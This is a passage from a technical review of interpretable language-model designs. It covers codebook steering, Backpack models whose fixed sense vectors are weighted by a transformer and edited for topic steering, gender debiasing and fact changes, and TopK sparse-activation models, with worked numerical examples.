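The last column shows how concentrated each topic's codes are. All 18 video-game codes are in four of the model's 384 heads, so even the "one code" intervention replaces an average of four or five of the eight codes in each of these heads. For songs it replaces only one or two, which may partly explain why the effect is smaller.

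Every percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests 40 texts per condition. With so few texts, the rises from 27.5 to 42.5 per cent for movies and from 20 to 32.5 per cent for songs could be due to chance. The "all codes" results are far too large to be due to chance. For the children's-story model, the team reports only the "one code" intervention, which raised mentions of fire from 2.5 to 100 per cent and of dragons from 2.5 to 65 per cent.

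A text counts as being on topic if it contains a word from a short list. For football the list is football, soccer, goal, stadium, fifa, player, trophy and league. For video games the list is only "game", so a report on a baseball game would also count. Most of the published examples are still convincing. Given the prompt "The war was fought", the unsteered model writes about Austria-Hungary and Serbia in 1914. With the video-game codes on, the war "was only the second game to deal with one-on-one battles". The topic often appears only after many words, at a point where it fits.

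The word lists do not measure quality. Tamkin and colleagues describe the steered children's stories as often incoherent, although the topic usually enters grammatically. They do not report how much steering damages the text, or whether a prompt or a conventional steering vector (a vector added to the hidden state) would work as well. They claim an advantage over steering vectors because users need not try different strengths. But choosing between one code and all codes is also a choice of strength, and it made a large difference.

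Tamkin and colleagues report steering only topic in the 2023 version of the work, and add the gender of pronouns in the 2024 conference version. They suggest steering sentiment, style and logical flow in future work, and they built no codebook model larger than the Wikipedia one. Other groups were developing sparse autoencoders for language models at the same time, but Tamkin and colleagues compare codebooks with these only by argument, not by experiment. They argue that if an autoencoder feature has a strength of 0.52, for instance, it is unclear whether the feature is weakly present or the model is unsure, and that codes avoid this ambiguity.

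### Later work on quantized states

Later projects have used parts of this design, but none of those below puts codebooks on every head or MLP block of a larger language model. The closest successor is *CodeUnlearn* (2024), which uses codes to make a language model forget selected information. It places a single codebook after an attention block's output has been added to the residual stream, so that information cannot bypass the codes at that point. Performance dropped significantly with only one active code, so the design allows several, which makes each code somewhat harder to interpret.

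*Interpretable by AI Mother Tongue* (2025) also builds quantization into a transformer, turning word representations into a finite set of symbols that people can count and trace. *Dynamic Latent Routing* (2026) shows in more detail what such codes mean, using 30 codes on addition problems. The codes vary in how closely they match a single subtask. One occurs at a single digit position and belongs to the same subtask 94 per cent of the time, while another occurs at all five positions and its most common subtask accounts for only 24 per cent of its uses. The codes that mix subtasks cluster at the positions where carrying varies most.

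An earlier result from outside language gives a reason to expect codes that mix concepts. *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (2024) examined a network that learns to predict how a game world changes. A few codes stood for things such as grass or water, but most had no consistent meaning. The proposed explanation is that training only required the codes to reconstruct the whole image together, so nothing pushed the network to give each object its own code. Similarly, Tamkin and colleagues' training rewards good predictions and close reconstructions, neither of which requires one concept per code.

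Codebooks fitted to already trained models have been compared directly with sparse autoencoders. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* assigns each token's hidden state at one layer to a single code and trains a decoder to predict a later layer from the codes. The decoder also has access to the unquantized states, so the codes do not carry all the information it uses. To test a code, the experimenters find the word that contributes most to a classification, remove the direction of its code from the representation of the whole text, and measure how much a classifier's accuracy falls.

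The test covered four models and three datasets. The method beat both kinds of autoencoder in 10 of the 12 combinations and was the best of all the methods in five. On LLaMA-2-7B, the largest model, removing the autoencoder directions changed accuracy by at most 0.3 per cent, but plain clustering beat the codebook on all three datasets. The comparison may also favor codes, because a code here approximates an entire hidden state, so removing its direction can take out much more than one concept. In a separate test, people who saw the method's output guessed the model's prediction correctly 78 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for clustering.

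*TRACE* (2026) adapts the same training scheme for control. It assigns a code to each token as the model writes, uses the codes so far to detect a developing risk, and edits the model's activations according to the concepts involved. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) instead quantizes the steps of a model's reasoning. It renders written reasoning as images, compresses these into discrete tokens, and keeps a separate decoder that can turn the tokens back into text.

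## How does a Backpack model predict text from fixed word vectors?

A codebook restricts what a transformer's blocks may pass on. The Backpack of Hewitt and colleagues leaves the transformer alone but uses it only to set the weights on each word's sense vectors. ("Word" here means a token.)

### From sense vectors to scores

Every word x has an embedding e(x), a learned vector of d numbers. A feed-forward network, FF, turns the embedding into k sense vectors:

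C₁(x), …, Cₖ(x) = FF(e(x)).

The network that produces a word's sense vectors takes only that word as input, so the vectors are the same in every text. The largest model has k = 16 sense vectors of dimension d = 768 for each word in GPT-2's vocabulary, or about 800,000 vectors in total (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*). Learning each vector separately would take about 618 million parameters, but the model needs only 46 million to produce them because all words share the same network.

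Alongside this, an ordinary transformer processes the whole text and produces a hidden state h for each position. These states never enter the prediction directly. For each sense ℓ, two learned linear maps, q and k, compare the state at the current position i with the state at each position j up to and including i:

αℓ(i, j) = softmax over j of qℓ(hᵢ) · kℓ(hⱼ).

These are the contextualization weights. None is negative, and for each sense they sum to 1 across the words of the text. The model multiplies every sense vector in the text by its weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with each word's embedding:

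o(i) = Σⱼ Σℓ αℓ(i, j) Cℓ(xⱼ)

score of word w = e(w) · o(i).

A softmax then gives the probabilities.

In a small example, the text is "river bank", each word has two senses, and only three words can come next. The embeddings of these three words are (1, 0) for "flooded", (0, 1) for "lent" and (1, 1) for "was".

| Sense vector | flooded | lent | was | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river, sense 1: (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
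| bank, sense 1: (−1, 3) | −1 | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| river, sense 2: (2, −2) | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| bank, sense 2: (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted sum: (2.6, −0.9) | 2.6 | −0.9 | 1.7 | |

The probabilities are 70 per cent for "flooded", 2 per cent for "lent" and 28 per cent for "was". Sense 1 of "bank" strongly favours "lent", but its weight is only 0.2. If the transformer had given it a weight of 0.9, "lent" would have reached 19 per cent. The weights for sense 1 sum to 1 across the words, so the model can lower the weight for "bank" only by raising it for another word.

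### Why a sense vector always pushes the same way

Substituting the sum into the formula for the score gives

score of w = Σⱼ Σℓ αℓ(i, j) [e(w) · Cℓ(xⱼ)].

The bracket depends only on the candidate word w and the context word xⱼ. Sun and Hewitt (2023) write in *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* that the context determines only how important a sense is. In the example, sense 1 of "bank" adds −0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 to the three scores when its weight is 0.2, and −0.9, 2.7 and 1.8 when its weight is 0.9. The proportions are the same in both cases, and the signs never flip because the weight can't be negative.

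This guarantee applies to scores and to the odds between any two words, so more weight on sense 1 of "bank" always raises the odds of "lent" over "flooded". It doesn't apply to the probability of a single word, which also depends on the other words' scores. Sense 1 adds more to the score of "lent" than to that of "was", and more to "was" than to "flooded". More weight on it therefore makes "was" more likely if the main alternative is "flooded", but less likely if it is "lent".

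The derivation also requires that nothing rescales the sum o(i) before the final step, so a Backpack leaves out the layer normalisation that a transformer would have there. Sun and Hewitt found that leaving it out made training less stable. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding up the separate contributions in the released 170-million-parameter Backpack reproduced the model's scores with a relative error of 4 × 10⁻⁷, which is rounding error.

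For a text of 512 tokens, the sum has 8,192 terms, too many to read, but a few matter much more than the rest. In a smaller Backpack that Skianis and colleagues trained, removing the ten terms that contributed most to the correct word lowered that word's log-probability by 3.5 nats on average, compared with 0.01 for removing ten random terms.

### Older models that fit the same equations

The continuous bag-of-words model, a version of word2vec from 2013, predicts a missing word from the words around it. It averages the vectors of the n surrounding words, then applies a linear map and a softmax. This is a Backpack with one vector per word (k = 1) and every weight equal to 1/n. The average ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" give the same result. In a Backpack language model, the weights depend on word order. Hewitt and colleagues chose the name because a backpack is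 like a bag but more orderly.

A single attention layer is also a Backpack if it works directly on word embeddings. Each head multiplies each word's embedding by two fixed matrices, then sums the results across words, weighted by attention. Each product depends only on the word, so it is a sense vector, and each head provides one sense per word.

The inputs to a transformer's second layer already contain information from other words, so the vector it adds for "bank" differs between a text about rivers and one about loans. The feed-forward blocks then apply a nonlinear function to the mixture, so it can no longer be split exactly into one part per word. To measure how much this affects a trained transformer, Skianis and colleagues treated all its attention heads as senses and tried to rebuild its output from them alone, which left a relative error of 0.85.

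Attempts to convert a finished transformer into a Backpack have failed so far. In *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, Cruz and Aji (2026) tried it on a model with 360 million parameters, and perplexity rose from 25.1 to between 196 and 357, depending on the training method. They attribute the rise to having too few senses. The 32 most important directions in the model's final hidden states account for only 84.9 per cent of their variance, and reaching 99 per cent takes 697 directions. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the available sense vectors change with the text, so the outputs together can cover many more than 32 directions. Cruz and Aji also say that it doesn't prove conversion impossible. Their alternative keeps the original hidden state and adds a sum of sense vectors to it. This preserves perplexity, but the senses then account for only part of each prediction.

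### How many senses a word needs

Hewitt and colleagues trained four Backpacks that differ only in the number of senses, on a shortened schedule:

| Senses per word | Parameters (millions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3 | 38.6 |
| 4 | 75.6 | 29.3 |
| 16 | 80.5 | 26.0 |
| 64 | 100.2 | 24.1 |

With one sense per word, "bank" always favours the same words in the same proportions, and the context can only make "bank" count for more or less. Going from one sense to four lowers the loss by 0.28 nats and adds less than 2 per cent to the parameters, so model size can't explain the gain. Going from 16 to 64 lowers the loss by 0.08 nats, but the model also grows by a quarter, so the cause of that gain is less clear. Skianis and colleagues also found that perplexity on Wikipedia text fell with more senses, from 34.6 with 4 to 30.4 with 16 and 28.0 with 64.

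### What the senses specialise in

Training doesn't tell the model what any sense should stand for, but the words that a sense favours give an idea. For "science", sense 3 favours "fiction" and "denial", sense 7 "replication" and "citation", sense 8 "experiments" and "rats", and sense 10 "settled". Several senses of "MacBook" presumably favour "Apple", an association that the team later edits. Senses with the same number often have similar roles across words:

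| Sense | Apparent role | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | next piece of text | pizza: cutter, maker; interest: rate, groups |
| 7 | associations of names | Apple: macOS, Siri; Messi: Argentina, Barcelona |
| 12 | relatedness | tasty: culinary, delicious; quickly: quick, fast |
| 14 | objects of verbs | build: bridges, wall; appreciate: nuance, beauty |

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a given sense number plays a similar role across words because all words share one sense network, or because the transformer learns to give similar weights to senses with similar roles. The pattern is loose, since sense 10 favours "settled" for "science" but gendered pronouns for "nurse". Similar roles also appear in Sun and Hewitt's Chinese model, whose tokens are single characters. One sense predicts the second character of two-character words, such as the city name Tianjin, and another favours characters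 with related meanings.

A Backpack's senses differ from dictionary senses. In a Backpack that Skianis and colleagues trained, the two senses most specific to "rock" both mix geology with music, favouring "shale" or "bedrock" alongside "punk". Cruz, Adelani and Aji (2026), who adapt Backpacks to other languages in *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation*, also caution that senses are continuous representations rather than discrete, interpretable categories.

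A list of the words a sense favours can also fail to show what the sense does. Every sense vector scores every token in the vocabulary, and the low scores may matter more than the high ones. *Interpretability and Controllability of Backpack LMs*, a student project by Chen and Kim that Hewitt mentored, found that sense 5 of "the" strongly lowers the scores of plural verbs such as "were", "have" and "remain".

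Hewitt and colleagues say that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, but they "believe no architecture is." In their view, an architecture only provides tools, and how useful a Backpack's guarantee about scores is depends on how well the senses have specialised for the purpose at hand. The guarantee also takes the weights as given, and a transformer as opaque as any other computes those weights.

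### Testing the senses on word similarity

Word-similarity tests are less subjective than word lists. People have rated how similar or related pairs of words are, and a model's ranking of the same pairs should agree with theirs. Hewitt and colleagues scored each pair by the cosine similarity of the two words' vectors for one sense, or by the lowest similarity across all 16 senses. The table gives rank correlations with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

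| Vectors | SimLex-999 | SimVerb-3500 | RG-65 | WordSim-353 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.442 | 0.367 | 0.679 | 0.684 |
| GPT-J-6B embeddings | 0.492 | 0.374 | 0.766 | 0.673 |
| Backpack, sense 12 | 0.522 | 0.471 | 0.754 | 0.749 |
| Backpack, sense 14 | 0.500 | 0.502 | 0.591 | 0.655 |
| Backpack, lowest of all senses | 0.540 | 0.471 | 0.653 | 0.607 |
| Best specialised method, one vector per word | 0.554 | 0.473 | 0.835 | 0.764 |

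Sense 12 scores higher than the embeddings of GPT-J-6B, a transformer with 35 times as many parameters, on three of the four tests and slightly lower on the fourth, which has only 65 pairs. Sense 14, which is for verb objects, is the best Backpack measure on verbs. Skianis and colleagues reran the tests on the released model and found the same pattern, with somewhat higher correlations.

The comparison with GPT-J is narrow because it uses only GPT-J's embedding table. A transformer builds most of its representation of word meaning in later layers, whereas a Backpack has to store everything a word can contribute in its sense vectors. The Backpack also benefits from having 16 senses, since a good one can be picked for each test. Still, the senses clearly carry a lot of information about word meaning, and different senses carry different kinds.

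### Can a sum of fixed vectors express "not"?

In response to a concern they say they have often heard, Hewitt and colleagues argue that a Backpack can handle negation even though it adds up fixed vectors. In the text "The film was not good. It was", some senses of "good" probably favour words like "great", and a Backpack can't subtract them. But they say the transformer can recognise the "not" and redistribute the weights, as long as the text contains senses that favour the right words.

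Chen and Kim's work on verbs shows how a Backpack model can rule out a word without any negative weight. They used pairs of sentences such as "the author laughs and smiles" and "the authors laugh and smile". The weights differ mainly on sense 5 of "the", which makes plural verbs less likely. When Chen and Kim ran singular sentences with the weights from their plural partners, the model switched to the plural verb in all 20 cases. The reverse swap worked in 13 of 20. In simpler sentences, such as "the author laughs", the first swap worked in only 7 of 20 cases and the reverse in only 1, so the subject's own senses must matter more there. Neither team tested negated sentences.

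Hewitt and colleagues also argue that with at least d linearly independent sense vectors, a sufficiently complex network could treat them as an arbitrary basis and combine them to produce any output. With 768 dimensions and 16 senses per word, a text needs at least 48 different words to supply that many vectors. Even then, producing every possible output from a basis requires negative weights. They say they don't know whether Backpacks are as expressive as transformers.

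Skianis and colleagues write that because a Backpack can't use negative weights, it can express "mostly finance, partly river" but not "finance, and not river". Suppose the words finance and river each have one sense vector, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every weighted average lies on the line between these two points, so the model can't reach (1.5, −0.5), which lies beyond the finance end.

Giving each word a second sense can solve this problem. If each word's first sense is 1.5 times its original vector and its second is −0.5 times that vector, then putting all the first-sense weight on the finance word and all the second-sense weight on the river word gives exactly (1.5, −0.5). When Skianis and colleagues trained small Backpacks on this kind of task, the squared error was 0.275 with either one or two senses, because training failed to find the two-sense solution. The error fell to 0.092 with four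 senses and 0.002 with sixteen.

They then built a Backpack that allows negative weights by computing two sets of softmax weights and subtracting a multiple of one from the other. On Wikipedia text with 16 senses, this lowered perplexity from 24.6 to 23.5, so banning negative weights makes prediction modestly worse. The relative gain from allowing them shrank from 4.4 per cent at 70 million parameters to 2.5 per cent at 350 million, although the larger models were trained on different text. The toy task suggests that the gain should also shrink as senses are added, but in shorter training runs it was largest at 16 senses, not at 4.

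In the new model, a financial context moves the weight of the river sense of "bank" from −0.10 to −0.50, apparently to rule out the river meaning. But this doesn't seem to be the main use of negative weights. When Skianis and colleagues removed the subtraction from the trained model, predictions worsened most after punctuation and word fragments, and slightly less after words with many meanings than after words with only one.

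## What changes when a sense vector is edited?

A sense vector adds to the scores in the same proportions in every text, so an edit to it should work the same way wherever the word occurs. The transformer that sets the contextualization weights doesn't take the sense vectors as input, so the edit doesn't change the weights for a given text. If a sense of "nurse" has a weight of 0.3 and an edit lowers its score for "she" by 10, the total score for "she" falls by exactly 3.

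In 2023, Hewitt and colleagues used this property to steer their 170-million-parameter Backpack towards a topic, reduce its gender bias and replace one of its associations.

### Steering towards a topic

The user supplies a few words, such as "arts" and "culture". For each of the roughly 800,000 sense vectors, the procedure adds up the scores the vector gives these words and divides by the highest score it gives any word. It then ranks the senses by the result. During generation, it multiplies each sense's contextualization weight by a factor that depends on the sense's rank:

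| Strength | Top 20% of senses | Next 20% | Remaining 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 3 | 1 |

At the highest strength, the weights of about 320,000 senses at least triple, so the change is broad rather than precise. Once the text contains words that a sense favours, the factor for that sense falls back towards 1, which should keep the model from repeating itself.

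Hewitt and colleagues compared this with PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), a much slower method from 2019 that uses gradients to steer an ordinary transformer as it generates text. They applied PPLM to a transformer with 124 million parameters, the same size as the one inside the Backpack. Each model generated 500 texts for each of 17 topics, and a text counted as on topic if a separate classifier gave the topic a probability above 50 per cent. MAUVE measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing, with 1 as the best score.

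| Model | On topic (%) | Tokens from the topic's word list (%) | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, unsteered | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.95 |
| PPLM, medium | 23.9 | 2.6 | 0.81 |
| PPLM, strong | 37.7 | 12.3 | 0.41 |
| PPLM, strongest | 40.8 | 18.8 | 0.25 |
| Backpack, unsteered | 7.4 | 0.0 | 0.92 |
| Backpack, strength 1 | 12.1 | 0.2 | 0.91 |
| Backpack, strength 2 | 24.3 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| Backpack, strength 3 | 35.3 | 3.5 | 0.83 |

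Without steering, the Backpack's text scores slightly lower than the transformer's, but steering reduces its quality much less. PPLM reaches the highest accuracy, but at that accuracy almost a fifth of its tokens come from the topic's word list.

Even at strength 3, about two thirds of the Backpack's texts are off topic. The MAUVE score pools all 17 topics, so it can hide failures on individual ones. One published sample for fashion, at strength 2, is almost entirely the word "fashion" with an occasional "style" or "week", and the classifier would presumably count it as a success.

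### Turning down a gendered sense

Hewitt and colleagues inspected the senses and found that sense 10 of many profession nouns favours the stereotypical pronoun. For "nurse", this sense gives "She" a score of +11.6 and "himself" a score of −13.4. For "developer", it gives "She" a score of −15.3. They multiplied this sense by a number below 1 to reduce the bias.

They tested the edit on 40 profession nouns in 13 sentence openings, such as "My CEO said that". For each combination, they divided the larger of the probabilities of "he" and "she" by the smaller, then averaged the ratios. An unbiased model would score 1.

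For comparison, the team edited the transformer by taking the difference between the embeddings of "he" and "she" as a gender direction and removing that direction from the noun's embedding. For both models, the team also tried tuning how much to remove for each noun, using five other sentence openings.

| Model and edit | Bias ratio | Cut in the ratio | Cut in the excess over 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
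| Transformer, unedited | 7.02 | – | – |
| Transformer, gender direction removed | 6.72 | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer, tuned removal | 7.02 | 0% | 0% |
| Backpack, unedited | 4.34 | – | – |
| Backpack, sense 10 removed | 2.88 | 34% | 44% |
| Backpack, tuned removal | 2.16 | 50% | 65% |

The last column gives the reductions of 44 and 65 per cent that the paper reports. Removing sense 10 lowers the ratio by 1.46, which is 44 per cent of its original excess over 1 (3.34). Even after tuning, one pronoun is on average about twice as likely as the other.

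The Backpack was less biased than the transformer before editing, and the team has no strong hypothesis about why. The transformer was also edited with a weak method, which changes only the noun's input embedding and none of the later layers. The setting is narrow, since each text contains a single profession and no other clue to gender. The team doesn't report how much the edit changes predictions other than pronouns.

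Skianis and colleagues measured these side effects in a similar test with 20 nouns and six templates. For each noun, they found the sense whose scores for "he" and "she" differed most, then halved its weight, removed it, or made its weight negative. They measured bias as the average gap between the log-probabilities of "he" and "she". They measured damage as the KL divergence between the edited and unedited predictions for all words without gender, a distance between probability distributions that is zero when they are identical.

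At 170 million parameters, making the weight negative worked best. It cut bias by 31.4 per cent in an ordinary Backpack, with damage of 0.173, and by 39.7 per cent in a version trained with negative weights, with damage of 0.056. However, the second model started out more biased, and the reported figures imply that both ended with a gap of about 1.2 nats, which makes one pronoun a little over three times as likely as the other. The second model's advantage was therefore the smaller damage. The pattern was the same at 350 million parameters but reversed at 70 million, and each comparison rests on a single training run.

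### Replacing Apple with HP

The third edit changes the sense vectors themselves. To make the model associate "MacBook" with HP, Hewitt and colleagues remove the part of each "MacBook" sense that points towards the embedding of "Apple" and add a matching amount of the embedding of "HP". If C is the sense vector, r the embedding to remove and a the one to add, the new sense is

C + (C · r / |r|²) (a/φ − r), where φ = |a|² / |r|².

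Suppose "Apple" is (2, 0), "HP" is (0, 1) and one sense of "MacBook" is (3, 1). This sense gives "Apple" a score of 6 and "HP" a score of 1. The factor C · r / |r|² is 6/4 = 1.5, and φ is 1/4, so the edit adds 1.5 × (−2, 4) = (−3, 6). The new sense is (0, 7), which gives "Apple" 0 and "HP" 7. The factor φ corrects for the different lengths of the two embeddings, so "HP" gains exactly the 6 points that "Apple" had. A sense that gives "Apple" a score of zero doesn't change. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the squared length of one of Apple's sense vectors instead of |r|², which doesn't match the projection that the text describes.)

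The only evidence is a few samples. After the edit, the model continues a sentence about the MacBook's form factor with HP and "its Linux-based computing strategy". After the team replaced the Patriots with the Colts in the senses of "Brady", the model writes about the quarterback's role on the Colts. The team did not measure how often such edits succeed or check for other errors afterwards. The edit also works in only one direction. The senses of "Apple" do not change, so a sentence about Apple's laptops can still lead to "MacBook".

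### Learning an edit from one example

In their 2024 follow-up on model editing, Hewitt and colleagues automated the choice of senses. They gave the model one simple statement for each thing it should learn, such as "The capital of Nauru is Yaren", then tested it on more complicated text, such as a paragraph that describes Nauru before the model has to name the capital. To limit the harm elsewhere, they allowed the model's loss on ordinary text to rise by at most 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 per cent, depending on the setting.

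To choose the senses, the method computes

importance = weight in the example − λ × average weight in ordinary text,

where λ sets how strongly to penalise senses that the model uses all the time. It selects about ten senses per example, and training adjusts these while nearly everything else stays fixed. Each step moves a sense towards the embedding of the wanted word and away from the average embedding of the words the model currently predicts. A sense with a higher weight moves further.

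For Nauru, the method selects senses of the token "aur" and raises their scores for the two tokens of "Yaren". Since senses belong to tokens, the change also applies to any other word containing the token "aur". Whether it matters there depends on the weight the transformer gives these senses.

The team compared this with adjusting all the parameters and with LoRA, a common method that makes only small additions to some of the matrices. The table shows the Backpack's success rates before the edit and the gains in percentage points under the strictest limit. The model succeeds if, for example, it gives the correct capital a probability of at least 20 per cent, or keeps the probabilities of "he" and "she" within a factor of 1.5 of each other.

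| Behaviour | Before (%) | All parameters | LoRA | Senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| Chief executives | 3.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | 76.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| Balanced pronouns | 9.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 12.0 |
| Agreement of rare verbs | 56.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 |
| Facts about recent topics | 23.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Average | 29.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.8 |

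Almost four fifths of the total gain comes from pronouns and verb agreement. Both are choices between two word forms, and a sense edit works by shifting the scores of particular words. The gains on facts are much smaller. At the loosest limit, the average gain from sense editing rises to 8.6 points, compared with 5.7 for adjusting all parameters.

Hewitt and colleagues checked for overgeneralisation using texts where the new lesson should not apply, such as a paragraph about Kyoto after the model has learned the capital of Japan. Sense editing did more damage on these texts than the other two methods under the two looser limits, but almost none under the strictest limit.

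Ordinary transformers can achieve better results on facts if the editing method receives more information. MEMIT rewrites feed-forward matrices so that the model links a given subject to a new fact. When the researchers specified which words named the subject, MEMIT gained 21.0 points on capitals and 21.8 on chief executives in a transformer with 6.9 billion parameters, under the middle limit. Sense editing in the Backpack gained 4.3 and 0.6 points under the same limit. The models differ too much in size for a direct comparison, but the result shows that the Backpack's advantage depends on what information the test gives the editing method.

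### Passing the edit to a larger model

GPT-J-6B has no sense vectors, but Hewitt and colleagues could still transfer the edits to it. They run the Backpack with and without the edit, take the difference in log-probability for each possible next token, and add it to GPT-J's own log-probabilities:

new score = GPT-J + β × (edited Backpack − original Backpack).

If the edit makes "Yaren" three times as likely in the Backpack, with β = 1 it also becomes about three times as likely in GPT-J, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The two models must share a vocabulary, which is why the team chose GPT-J. Running the Backpack twice takes only slightly more compute than running it once, because both versions use the same contextualization weights.

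Under the strictest limit, this method raised GPT-J's average success rate by 4.1 points, compared with 1.0 for LoRA on GPT-J itself. Under the middle limit, LoRA did slightly better, gaining 6.1 points against 5.6. Under the loosest limit, adjusting all of GPT-J's parameters gained 11.5 points, compared with 8.3 from this method. The team tried 25 training configurations for each method on the Backpack but only 10 for GPT-J, and they found the results very sensitive to these settings, so the comparison may favour the Backpack somewhat.

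### When tokens are smaller than words

Most Chinese words consist of several characters, and Sun and Hewitt gave each character its own senses. Their larger Backpack has 134 million parameters and a perplexity of 9.18, compared with 8.87 for a transformer with 104 million parameters. A word's meaning can come from the senses of its characters only if the model combines them consistently, so Sun and Hewitt measured how much each character's share of the total weight on a word varied between contexts. The share stayed within 20 per cent of its average in more than 90 per cent of cases for compound words, loanwords and idioms alike.

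The word for "soldier", 士兵, combines a character for "man" or "warrior" with one for "arms". Removing sense 15 from the second character reduced the word's bias ratio from 58.1 to 21.3. Similar edits reduced the ratio from 23.6 to 9.5 for "police", but only from 4.7 to 3.7 for "teacher". Removing the gender direction from a transformer's embeddings reduced the ratio for "soldier" from 70.3 to 55.6 and barely affected the ratio for "police".

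Finding the right sense was harder than in English. Sun and Hewitt write that sense 3 contributed most to the bias, yet their main results come from removing sense 15. Removing sense 3 helped with "police" but not with other words. Removing sense 15 from both characters of a word worked less well than removing it from one. They suspect that gender information is spread over several senses.

Sun and Hewitt could also shift the emphasis within a word. The Chinese word for "beach", 沙滩, begins with the character for "sand". Multiplying this character's senses by four, while holding the word's total contribution constant, made the character for "particle" 1.7 times as likely to follow and the one for "sea" 0.6 times as likely. Amplifying the second character's senses had the opposite effect. This only works if the characters carry meaning, and in many foreign names and loanwords they only represent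 sounds.

### Other languages and larger models

Cruz and colleagues adapted English Backpacks to Estonian, Indonesian, Swahili and Turkish. They trained the models on pairs of translated sentences and rewarded them for producing similar mixtures of senses for both sentences. The adapted models beat a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the same data by 3.6 percentage points on average, but they are still weak, getting only 51 to 55 per cent right on a reasoning test with two options per question. Adapting the model to Chinese worked less well, because the English tokenizer breaks Chinese text into long strings of fragments.

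In one test, keeping only the most heavily weighted sense of each token raised the loss from about 3 nats to almost 9. Although a single sense may have a recognisable role, the model writes fluently only with the whole mixture.

Senses added to an already trained model can also be edited, though the published effects are tiny. Cruz and Aji add a sum of senses to the hidden state of a frozen model with 360 million parameters. To make suitable synonyms of a word more likely, they increased the contribution of one sense by 20 per cent in 5,161 cases, choosing the sense from the model's own top predictions. The synonyms became more likely in 90 per cent of cases, compared with 51 per cent when they increased a random sense instead, but the synonyms' combined probability rose by only about 0.1 per cent of its previous value.

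Cruz and colleagues trained the largest Backpacks in this literature, using transformers of up to 762 million parameters to compute the weights. Perplexity on Indonesian text fell from 10.6 with the smallest transformer to 8.2 with the largest, so the design benefits from scale in this range. But they did not test whether editing individual senses can steer or debias these models. The largest Backpack with published debiasing results is the 350-million-parameter model of Skianis and colleagues. Neither team trained a Backpack with a billion parameters, so neither shows whether its methods would work at that size.

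## What happens when each layer keeps only its largest activations?

TopK language models constrain the transformer itself, which a Backpack leaves unrestricted. At the end of most layers, they keep the k largest numbers in the hidden state and set the rest to zero. Takahashi and colleagues explain on their project page that the idea was to build the sparse autoencoder into the language model from the start.

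### Keeping the k largest

Let x be a hidden state and τₖ(x) its k-th largest entry. Each entry of the output is

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) if xᵢ ≥ τₖ(x), and 0 otherwise,

where f is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU. For x = (0.2, 3, −1, 1.5) and k = 2, the second-largest entry is 1.5, so the output is (0, 3, 0, 1.5). The rule compares signed values, so it would also remove a −5. With ReLU, a unit can therefore signal something only by being positive.

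Training methods for language models have developed around dense states, so Takahashi and colleagues phase the constraint in, which they call annealing:

y = α f(x) + (1 − α) TopK(x).

The factor α falls steadily from 1, where the state is dense, to 0, where the constraint applies in full. At α = 0.5, the example with ReLU gives (0.1, 3, 0, 1.5), because the two largest entries keep their full values and the 0.2 is halved.

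Keeping only the largest activations doesn't require the straight-through estimator that a codebook needs. The surviving activations keep their values, so gradients pass through them as usual. Removed activations get no gradient through this step, except during annealing, when they get a partial one. This may be partly why annealing helped the models converge.

### The settings

The models follow the design of Meta's Llama and have 8, 16 or 24 layers, and the largest has roughly a billion parameters. Their hidden states have 1,024 or 2,048 numbers, and k is 64, so about 6 or 3 per cent of them can be non-zero. Takahashi and colleagues trained each model for 20,000 steps on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text, and phased in the constraint over the first 4,000 steps. They also trained a dense model of each size on the same data.

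Since 64 numbers can hold less than a full state, the team recommends widening the hidden state. They keep the feed-forward blocks at their old width, which limits the growth in parameters. Lowering k hurt prediction. Making the last two layers sparse did too, which is why they stay dense. Two unrestricted layers therefore stand between the last sparse state and the scores for the next token. Unlike a Backpack's sense vector, a TopK unit has no fixed effect on those scores.

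### Compared with a codebook

A codebook adds every chosen code at full length, so only the choice of codes carries information. Each active TopK unit also has a strength, which carries information too. By the formula used earlier for codes, specifying which 64 of 1,024 units are active takes about 341 bits. Giving their strengths at 16 bits each takes another 1,024 bits. The total is about a twelfth of what a dense state can hold. Three quarters of that total is in the strengths, which a list of active units leaves out.

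Each TopK unit is one coordinate of the residual stream, so a model with 1,024 coordinates has only 1,024 units per layer. If it represents more features than that, some of them have to share units. Codebooks and autoencoders added after training don't have this limit. A codebook's codes are learned directions, and both codes and autoencoder features can far outnumber the dimensions of the vector they represent.

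Codebooks leave the residual stream intact, whereas TopK restricts the whole hidden state that a layer passes on, so it can also remove information the layer received from earlier ones.

### Two measures of selectivity

Takahashi and colleagues use two kinds of entropy to measure how specialised a unit is. Token entropy measures how widely a unit's activation spreads over the vocabulary. For each token d, they add up the unit's activation wherever d occurs in a corpus and divide by the unit's total activation, which gives a share p(d). The token entropy is

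H = −Σ p(d) log p(d).

A unit that is active only on "work" has an entropy of zero. If half of a unit's activation falls on "work" and a quarter each on "job" and "labour", its entropy is 1.5 bits.

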